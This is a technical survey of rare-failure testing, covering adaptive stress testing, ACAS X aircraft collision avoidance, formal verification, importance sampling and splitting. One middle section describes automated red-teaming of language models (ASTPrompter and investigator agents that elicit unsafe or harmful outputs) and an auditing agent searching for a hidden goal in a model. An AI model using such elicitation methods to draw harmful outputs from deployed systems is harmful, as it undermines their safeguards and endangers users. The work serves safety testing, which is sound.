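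Many simulators don't reveal their internal state, so the solver can't save a position and return to it. Lee and colleagues get around this by letting the solver choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds in the same order always reproduce the same run, so a list of seeds can stand for a state. But similar seeds don't produce similar disturbances, so the solver can only draw a new disturbance, not slightly adjust an existing one.

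Deep reinforcement learning can make such adjustments. A neural network takes the simulation's state as input and outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the solver draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training shifts the network towards disturbances that led to high rewards. This version requires access to the state. For ship simulators that hide part of it, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations.

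Although researchers call all of this black-box testing, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that only the tested system is a black box. The environment has to supply the probability of every disturbance, so somebody must first build a probabilistic model of it.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) compares the two solvers on a simulated car approaching a crossing at about 25 miles per hour. The car brakes for pedestrians in the road but ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb. At each step, the agent sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The disturbance model is a bell curve centred on zero, so the most likely case is a pedestrian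 who walks straight on at a steady pace and is measured without error.

The table gives the number of simulator steps and the total reward of the best collision found. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Starting position | Tree search: steps per run | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
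| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 16.1 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found the higher-scoring collision every time, but its advantage in speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues report that it needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but they multiplied the tree search averages by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Even with that multiplication, deep learning needed 43% as many steps as tree search for the pedestrian at 4 metres. Without it, tree search reached its first collision in that case in about a fortieth of the steps deep learning took. The counts also measure different things, because the tree search count stops at the first collision, while the deep learning count continues until the solution is finished.

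The rewards also differ from true log-probabilities. For each step, Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. Under a bell curve, the log-probability falls by M²/2 instead, which can reverse the ranking of two collisions. Their formula subtracts 2.4 for one violent step with M = 10 and 6.9 for ten mild steps with M = 1, so it favors the violent path. Under the bell curve, the log-probability falls by 50 for the violent step and only 5 for the ten mild ones, so the mild path is far more likely. The search may therefore have missed the most likely collision under its own disturbance model.

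The car's designers could also learn little from two of the three scenarios, because the pedestrian was to blame. The car was at fault in the collision with the pedestrian at 4 metres. That pedestrian did almost nothing unusual, and the car noticed them too late because it didn't look beyond the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions that are the car's fault, though this would require a formal definition of blame.

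### Waypoints from San Francisco to Los Angeles

Moss and colleagues tested part of a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The software turns a list of waypoints and winds into a detailed path of straight lines and arcs. The agent chose the waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The team counted it as a failure if the reported length of an arc differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

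Each of four methods was given 5,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing with tree search produced 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method produced 24, and direct sampling produced 5. The cross-entropy method is a form of importance sampling that repeatedly refits its proposal distribution to the most extreme cases. Drawing routes from a database of real ones, which was close to the developers' usual practice, produced no failures. The failures from adaptive stress testing were also about ten times as likely as those from direct sampling.

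The 4,394 failures amount to 88% of the runs, but this is not the software's failure rate, because the agent kept returning to failures it had already found. The 5 failures in 5,000 random runs are better evidence of that rate and suggest it is about 0.1% under the simulator's distribution. The software also did not have 4,394 separate faults, since many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some differed only slightly. Still, only adaptive stress testing found certain failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical.

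Their reward probably added to the repetition. They wanted severe failures as well as likely ones, so for each failure they added a severity score to log P and multiplied the sum by 100. If the sum is negative, multiplying it lowers the score instead of raising it. When log P is −300, a path with a 27-foot error scores about −20,000, while a path with an acceptable 9-foot discrepancy scores about −310. The error has to reach roughly 200 feet before the failing path scores higher than the acceptable one. This reward therefore steers the search away from small errors, even though they count as failures.

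### From disturbances to prompts

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, carried the method over to language models. The agent is itself a language model, the attacker, and its disturbances are passages of text. Each test starts from a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacker adds a passage, the tested model continues the text, and the two alternate for three turns. The reward for a passage a, given the conversation s so far, is

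α × U(reply) + ζ × U(passage and reply) + γ × log p(a | s) / (length of a)

where U is the probability of unsafe content according to a judge model, Llama Guard 3, and α, ζ and γ are weights. p(a | s) is the probability that the tested model would have written the passage itself. During training, the attacker writes two passages at each turn, and the update makes the one with the higher reward more probable.

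When ASTPrompter attacked Llama-3.1 8B, 39% of the model's replies were unsafe. The rate was 7.4% for an attacker that Hardy and colleagues only fine-tuned on a collection of toxic prompts; 5.7% for AdvPrompter, an existing method that they trained only on successful attacks; and 3.0% for hostile prompts written by people. ASTPrompter's passages were 2.1 times as likely per token as AdvPrompter's, though slightly less likely than the fine-tuned attacker's. When Hardy and colleagues put less weight on likelihood, the attacks became more successful and less natural.

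ASTPrompter's passages were less likely than what an untuned model would have written by a factor of 1.82 per token, which multiplies to about 160,000 over 20 tokens. Dividing by the length obscures this difference, because the average per token can stay the same while the probability of the whole passage shrinks. ASTPrompter therefore finds text that is unsurprising word by word, which is not quite the most likely failure.

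Its probabilities also come from the tested model, not from users. This makes some sense for the models Hardy and colleagues tested, which had no instruction training and simply continue a text. For a chatbot, what the model would write is a poor guide to what people will ask. They found that success depended almost entirely on the attacker. The one trained against Mistral 7B scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on average for unsafe replies from each of four models, while the one trained against TinyLlama scored about 0.07 on all four. The attackers may have learned to write passages that draw unsafe replies from any such model, rather than to exploit one model's particular weaknesses.

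Red-teaming often ignores how likely a failure is. Methods that optimise only for success can produce gibberish prompts that are easy to filter out and that no ordinary user would type. These prompts still show that a failure exists, and a determined attacker could use them. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) edits prompts over several rounds to make a model invent facts. It acknowledges that its success rates measure vulnerability under pressure, not how often models invent facts in real use.

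The most interesting successor to ASTPrompter is the investigator agent of Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Given a target output y, the investigator writes a prompt x that should produce it. Its objective is the average of

log p(y | x) + β₁ × (−log q(x | y)) + β₂ × log p(x)

where p is the tested model's probability and q the investigator's own. The first term rewards success, the second rewards variety and the third rewards natural prompts. If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator draws prompts from p(x | y), the probability that x was the prompt given that the model produced y. Adaptive stress testing looks for the peak of such a distribution, whereas the investigator tries to reproduce all of it.

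Li and colleagues first ran the tested model on ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the model's answer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the investigator more successful. On a set of harmful requests, the trained investigators succeeded in 100% of cases against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B.

Very rare behaviours are harder to find because the investigator almost never receives a reward. A speaker in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes addressing this by sampling answers from a separate proposal model and using them to calculate a smoother reward. This reward is called the *propensity bound*, and it is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers match a given description, according to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*.

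### Local optima, copies and wrong models

None of these searches guarantees that the failure it finds is the most likely one. In the pedestrian study, tree search found a collision in every scenario, but Koren and colleagues discovered higher-scoring collisions only because they also tried deep learning. A third solver might have done better than both. Tree search approaches the best path as the number of runs grows without limit, but real tests have a limited number of runs.

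An obvious response is to restart the search several times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that tries to uncover a hidden goal in a language model. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. But four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance, would include at least one success 43% of the time. If there were more than a handful of agents, they probably missed some of the same things, or the system failed to recognise some of the right answers.

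Searches also return near-copies of one failure. Some of Li and colleagues' investigators learned mainly to prompt the model to repeat the target text. To prevent this, they trained new investigators in rounds and penalised prompts that earlier investigators tended to produce. An investigator from a later round learned to open with a topic or summary that led naturally to the target.

Other methods choose tests for variety. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, select new test inputs by how much their wording differs from earlier ones, and they found failures with fewer tests. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for as many diverse, recurring failure modes as possible within a fixed budget. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, counts only new failures because a search that starts from known failures can replay them. But a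 search that must avoid the most likely failures for the sake of variety will return less likely ones, and two prompts with very different wording can still trigger the same fault.

Neither restarts nor variety can correct a wrong disturbance model. Suppose pedestrians' movements vary twice as much as the model assumes. A movement that is 4 standard deviations from the average under the model is then really only 2 away, and its probability density in the model is too low by a factor of about 200. Over ten such steps the error grows to a factor of about 10²³, which is easily enough to make the wrong failure rank as the most likely. The pedestrian model of Koren and colleagues is certainly wrong in one respect, because its pedestrians never react to the car, and only data on real pedestrians can correct this.

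Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if the search finds nothing, it is unclear whether no failure was possible or the solver missed one. The rule of three can't give an upper bound on the probability of failure here, because it doesn't apply to runs in which an agent chose the disturbances.

A failure the search finds is useful even if a more likely one exists. A car that ignores people at the kerb needs fixing even if other kinds of collision are more likely. Developers can also train the system on the failures. Hardy and colleagues used their attacker's passages as negative examples for GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and the average unsafe score of its replies fell by 44% on one set of attacks and 53% on another.

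After a repair, the engineer has to search again, because a different failure is now the most likely. The second search may take less computation than the first. In the ship study, an agent that had learned to cause collisions with one version of a collision avoidance system was also effective against another version.

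## Aircraft collision avoidance: one system simulated, searched and proved

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for ACAS X, a family of systems that help aircraft avoid midair collisions. Other researchers have run ACAS X through millions of simulated encounters and proved theorems about it, so readers can compare the kinds of evidence on nearly the same system, though the teams examined different development versions.

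### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) designed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives pilots vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb", typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, advises turns left or right. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

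ACAS X chooses its advice using a large table of scores, as *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the advice given determine the probabilities of the next state. They set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for an alert. For every state on a grid and every possible piece of advice, an algorithm computed a score, which is the expected total of all later penalties. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at the nearest grid points and picks the advice with the lowest result.

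Alerts carry a penalty because pilots would not accept a system that constantly interrupts them. The best table by this measure therefore leaves some risk of collision in exchange for fewer alerts. In some encounters the aircraft are also too close for any manoeuvre to help. No one could therefore prove that ACAS X never fails, so the useful questions were how often it fails and whether it could have done better.

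### Eighty million simulated encounters

MIT Lincoln Laboratory addressed the first question by simulating ACAS Xa and TCAS on large sets of encounters. Lee and colleagues report the probability of a near collision per encounter, which they took from an unpublished 2018 FAA document.

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 in 10,000 | 1.74 in 10,000 | 20% |
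| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 in 10,000 | 3.63 in 10,000 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 in 10,000 | 187 in 10,000 | 54% |

The laboratory fitted LLCEM, a statistical model of how aircraft fly when they meet, to radar data from the whole US airspace. ACAS Xa's failure probability is about 107 times higher on SA01 than on LLCEM because the reference distributions differ. The ranking is more reliable than the probabilities, since ACAS Xa did better on all three sets. It also issued 52% fewer alerts on a fourth set.

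The LLCEM runs had a 37% chance of missing a kind of near collision that occurs once in six million encounters. If real pilots or sensors behave in ways that the simulator never generates, more runs won't reveal any failures that result.

### Searching for near collisions

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely path to a near collision from a given starting position. They drew 100 two-aircraft starting positions from LLCEM and let the search control how the pilots flew when they were not following advice. Both aircraft carried ACAS X, the sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The search therefore could not find failures caused by faulty sensor readings or by pilots ignoring advice.

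The search found a near collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. That is about a thousand times the rate in the LLCEM simulations, because here an adversary chose the pilots' movements. Direct sampling with the same computing time found none.

In one of the near collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others required sharp turns or a sudden dive just as the aircraft were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it gives advice, and the simulator left out these warnings. The search may therefore have ranked some failures as more likely than they are.

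With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. The most instructive came from how ACAS X coordinates advice between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In these encounters all three received conflicting messages, so ACAS X instructed them all to hold the same vertical rate, and they closed in on each other.

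In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran a simulator for each system side by side, with the same random seeds, and rewarded the search for a near collision with ACAS X but penalised it for one with TCAS. They searched from 2,700 starting positions, used three hours of computing for each, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X, all from just 10 starting positions. When they swapped the two systems' roles, they found 39 near collisions with TCAS, from 22 starting positions.

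Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the second number is higher, which agrees with the large simulations. This is weak support, because search counts are not failure rates. The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because once the two systems give different advice, the same seed can make the pilots fly differently in the two simulators.

Individual cases show problems that the counts and the average improvement of 20% do not. ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts by waiting longer, which can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed before they could do so, and its next advisories brought them back together. With TCAS, which gave no advice, they passed safely.

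### Proofs about regions of the sky

To cover infinitely many flight paths at once, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a *safe region* for each piece of advice. This is a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near collision.

Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, and then climbs at 25 feet per second or faster. The slowest climb allowed takes 3.1 seconds to reach that speed and gains 39 feet in the process. From then on, the height gained after t seconds is at least

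25t − 39 feet

This passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder flying level at the original altitude needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally, a near collision is impossible, even if the pilot climbs much faster than required. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before responding needs 10.6 seconds to pass 100 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then checked the ACAS X table against the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7% is not the share of the table that is safe, because it includes points where no advice was provably safe. The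 2.3% is also not a failure probability, because it counts rare and common states equally.

In one of the counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending. Without an advisory, the two would cross in altitude and pass safely. But ACAS X advises "do not climb", and the aircraft levels off in the intruder's path.

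The first safe regions did not account for ACAS X changing its advice in time to prevent a collision. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves that a second set of regions, which allow for a later correction, is safe. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. Some of these may still be harmless, because staying within the regions is enough for safety but not always necessary.

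The proofs assume perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. They also assume that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and receives no advice of its own. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, point out that severe restrictions on the intruder limit what such guarantees mean in practice. Jeannin and colleagues call their check of the table a thorough test, not a verification. They did not check between grid points, where interpolation can select advice that is not the best at any surrounding point.

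### Proofs about the networks in ACAS Xu

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties that also hold between grid points. The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft, and it outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice.

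The team wrote ten properties and tested each on the networks it applied to. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Of 171 combinations of network and property, the Reluplex verifier proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5.

Thirty-five of the counterexamples violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The team later decided that violating it was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so these counterexamples showed a fault in the specification. The last counterexample was a real error by one network, which departed from the table's advice despite a large vertical separation.

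These proofs need no assumptions about pilots, sensor noise or the intruder's future path, because each property concerns a single calculation from inputs to scores. For the same reason, they do not show that the aircraft avoids a collision. A network that never outputs "clear of conflict" might still advise turning the wrong way or too late. It also runs every second and can reverse its advice. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the advice prevents collisions to future work.

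### From the network to the aircraft

To answer that question, a verifier has to track how the advice changes the aircraft's position and how the new position changes the advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near collision. They computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether their advice would have led there. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the path reached a starting point more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) away.

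The researchers rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before feeding them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite. When the rounded system failed, they made the grid finer, and eventually found collisions in the system that used the original networks too.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the system's advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured ACAS Xu. A real system faces harder conditions, but it should at least be safe in these. With a tighter restriction on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The collisions they found show that failures exist under the model, but not how often one would happen.

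*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that other proofs of this kind, with the aircraft's motion included, succeeded for two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

### When rounding breaks a proof

The rounding problem that the VNN-COMP organisers ran into also affects the Reluplex proofs. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, which are rounded. They monitored the accumulated error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the proofs are sound.

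In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to break proofs that a different verifier, MIPVerify, had produced for image classifiers. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added tiny random variations to it, looking for one where rounding errors changed the label. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the same kind of network, and broke the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. With the calculation method most prone to rounding error, they succeeded in half of the cases.

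Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of all such proofs are false. They also didn't test ACAS Xu. Rounding in that system would presumably change the advice only where two scores are almost equal, which may rarely matter, but a proof is supposed to cover those cases too.

The problem is avoidable for networks with few inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) adds a step that rounds the inputs to a fixed set of values, then runs the network on every possible rounded input. This checks the program's actual calculations, including rounding errors, so the result holds as long as the onboard computer calculates in the same way. On the ACAS Xu networks, it was also much faster than analysing their internal computations.

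### Where the findings overlap

The methods found several of the same faults, so it would be wrong to credit proof or stress testing alone for them. The ACAS X team had independently discovered the "do not climb" error through simulation. Simulations had also revealed the discrepancy behind the one genuine error that Katz and colleagues report, and the developers already knew about the problem with three aircraft.

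The methods differ mostly in what they could cover. Only the large simulations estimated how often ACAS X fails and showed that it is safer than TCAS overall. Stress testing found failures involving turns or conflicting advice to several aircraft, both of which the model of Jeannin and colleagues excludes. Bak and Tran found collisions that the properties proved by Katz and colleagues do not rule out. The proofs covered every input in a stated region, which no number of simulations could do.

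Researchers also used the methods to improve one another. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of their first counterexamples into test encounters for the full ACAS X system, which resolved many of these encounters by later changing its advice. That result led them to develop the second set of safe regions.

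## Importance sampling and splitting: from found failures to a probability

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but can't give a failure rate, because an agent chooses the disturbances. Importance sampling also steers the test towards failures, but the tester knows how much this changes the probability of each case and can correct for it when estimating the failure rate.

### Importance weights

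Importance sampling weights each case by its probability in reality divided by its probability in the test. If a failure is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in reality, the tester counts each occurrence as a thousandth of a failure.

Let p(x) be the probability of x under the reference distribution, as before, and let q(x) be its probability under the proposal distribution, from which the tester actually draws. Let f(x) be 1 if x leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability P is the sum of f(x)p(x) over all x, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

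P = Σ f(x) p(x) = Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is the average value of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) when x comes from q. The tester can therefore draw x₁, …, xₙ from q and estimate P as

[f(x₁) w(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) w(xₙ)] / n, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) is called the *importance weight*. For continuous quantities, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

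This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would average out to P over many repetitions of the whole test, as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can really happen. Even then, a poor choice of q makes the estimate vary widely from one repetition to the next.

The ideal proposal is q*(x) = f(x)p(x)/P, which draws only failures, each as often as it occurs among real failures. Every weight then equals P, so a single draw gives P exactly. Nobody can use q* directly because writing it down requires knowing P. The peak of q* is the most likely failure, which adaptive stress testing looks for.

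### A bell curve beyond five

Suppose a system receives one disturbance, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and fails if the disturbance exceeds 5. The failure probability, P, is about 2.87 in 10 million. Estimating P by direct sampling with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/P draws, or 350 million.

Now let the proposal be the same bell curve centred on 5. About half the draws fail, and their weights are

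w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x)

A draw of exactly 5 has a weight of 3.7 in a million, and a draw of 6 has a weight of 2.5 in 100 million. The average squared weight, counting non-failures as zero, is 6.68 × P², so the variance of a single draw is 5.68 × P². Reducing the error of the average to 10% therefore takes 5.68/0.01, or about 570 draws, which is roughly 600,000 times fewer than with direct sampling.

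The draws do not all contribute equally, because those near 5 have about 150 times the weight of those near 6. The *effective sample size* measures this:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Both sums run over the failing draws. The effective sample size equals the number of failing draws if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. Here the 570 draws include about 285 failures, whose effective sample size is about 85. A very small value means that the estimate depends on a few draws.

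### The tail that nobody sampled

If the system also fails when the disturbance is below −5, the failure probability doubles to 5.73 in 10 million. A tester who knows only about failures above 5 might still use the proposal centred on 5, which is ten standard deviations from −5. The 570 draws will almost certainly include none below −5, so the estimate stays at about 2.87 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 0.29. The true value is about ten standard errors higher. The tester can't detect the problem from the effective sample size, which is still 85, or from anything else in the data.

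This is a missed failure mode. The estimate is still unbiased, because the proposal gives the left tail a tiny positive probability. About one test in 2 × 10²⁰ would include a draw from that tail, and its weight would push the estimated probability into the tens of trillions. These rare, huge estimates bring the average up to the correct value, but in practice every test gives half that value. Importance sampling therefore usually underestimates the failure probability when the proposal covers the failures poorly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for language models and calls it "under-coverage".

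Even so, a twentieth of the estimate, here 1.4 in 100 million, is a 95% lower bound on the failure probability P, however bad the proposal, as long as the tester fixes the proposal before the final draws. This is because the estimate is never negative and its average is at most P, so by Markov's inequality it can exceed 20 × P in at most 5% of tests. There is no matching upper bound, because the estimate can be far too low in almost every test.

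A tester who knows about both tails can fix this by taking half of the draws from a bell curve centred on 5 and half from one centred on −5, and using the average of the two densities as q(x) in the weights. About 570 draws are again enough for a 10% error.

A common precaution against unknown failure modes is *defensive importance sampling*, which takes some of the draws from the reference distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from there, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the estimates in the trillions. But it would still take about 35 million draws on average to get one from the left tail, so the precaution doesn't find the missing failures.

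Long sequences of disturbances are harder to handle, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that defensive sampling can limit the weight of each step without limiting the product. Small mismatches also build up. If failures involve 100 disturbances and the proposal centres each one half a standard deviation from where it should be, the effective sample size falls by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

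### The cross-entropy method

The bell-curve example was easy because we knew where the failures were. When their location is unknown, the tester can learn a proposal in rounds. The *cross-entropy method* starts with the reference distribution and a score for how close each case came to failure. In each round, it draws a batch, keeps the most dangerous cases (the top tenth, say), and refits the proposal to them using their importance weights. The fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the ideal one.

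For the event "above 5", the proposal can be a bell curve with an adjustable centre, which is refitted by moving the centre to the weighted average of the cases kept. With large batches, the top tenth of the first round lies above 1.28 and averages 1.76. The second round draws from a bell curve centred at 1.76, keeps the cases above 3.04 and moves the centre to 3.32. The third round moves it to 4.80. In the fourth, more than a tenth of the cases exceed 5, so the method keeps all the cases above 5, and the final centre is 5.19.

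The result can only be as good as the family of proposals the method can choose from. No single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 covers both tails of the two-sided event.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to self-driving software on a simulated stretch of California highway, where the tested car drove among five others. The reference distribution covered the cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 neural network weights that determined how the other five drove. The team had learned these weights from recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as direct sampling.

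For software that steered by camera, the two methods gave these probabilities of a dangerous run, per 100,000 runs, with standard errors:

| Threshold | Cross-entropy method, 50,000 runs | Direct sampling, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The cross-entropy method had the smaller standard error at the three lowest thresholds, where dangerous runs are rarest. But its estimate was lower than direct sampling's at all four thresholds, and less than half as high at 0.24. This could be chance, especially as the four rows overlap (a run below 0.22 is also below 0.25). A learned proposal that missed some kinds of dangerous run would also tend to produce low estimates. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted the search to distributions fairly close to the original one,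 partly to keep the weights stable, and this may have prevented it from finding some failures.

The run counts also exclude the runs used to learn the proposal. The camera software needed only 20,000 of these. For a second driving program that relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, the team used 500,000 runs to learn the proposal and 100,000 for the estimate. At the rarest threshold, the estimate was 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. Direct sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. The learned proposal was still useful for diagnosis, because it showed that accidents became more frequent when the other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster.

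Uesato and colleagues, working at the same time as Webb and colleagues, whose method is described below, studied failures of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Direct sampling could miss these failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computation as training had used. Uesato's team therefore trained a model to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure and concentrated the tests on those. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data for this model, so they used failures of weaker versions from earlier in the agent's training. The approach depends on the finished agent failing under conditions similar to those where earlier versions failed, so it could easily miss a failure that appeared only late in training.

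### Splitting

Splitting avoids importance weights altogether. It also uses a score s(x) for how close a case came to failure, but it divides the path to failure into levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which is failure itself. Every case that reaches one level has also passed all the lower ones, so

P = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

where the bar means "given that". If there are six levels and each factor is 0.1, P is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester never has to estimate any probability smaller than a tenth.

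Suppose the tester starts with 5,400 draws from the reference distribution. The first level is the score that a tenth of them reach. The program copies those 540 cases until it has 5,400 again, then makes a series of small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that would take a case below the level, and accepts the others with a probability chosen so that the cases still follow the reference distribution above that level. The next level is the score that a tenth of the new cases reach, and the process repeats until the cases fail.

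If the cases at each level were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 5,400), or 1/600. The six variances would add up to 1%, which gives a typical error of 10%. Splitting would use 32,400 cases, while direct sampling would need 100 million for the same accuracy. But the copies start out identical and take many changes to become different. With 1,000 changes per copy, the five rounds of copying would require 27 million runs of the system, and most of the advantage would be gone. Splitting saves more when failures are rarer, because making the failure ten times rarer adds only one level but multiplies the number of cases direct sampling needs by ten.

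Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, compared splitting with formal verification. They tested a small neural network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that verifiers could settle. Of these, 172 had counterexamples and 328 had none. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and gave a probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. By the rule of three, those 8 failure probabilities are probably below 3 in 10 billion. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and direct sampling took about 3 minutes.

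A counterexample from splitting is as conclusive as one from a verifier, but a reported zero is not a proof. The program stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and the true probability could be larger than the estimate. The 328 correct zeros are good evidence that a zero is reliable for a network with six inputs, but much weaker evidence for larger networks.

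In another experiment, Webb and colleagues checked 50 images of handwritten digits for small changes that would alter the network's label. A verification method proved that some images had no such change, which gave a lower bound on the share of robust images. Splitting found such changes for others, which gave an upper bound. For larger changes, the verification method ran out of memory, but splitting still worked. They also ran splitting on a network with about two million parameters, and the results agreed with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare.

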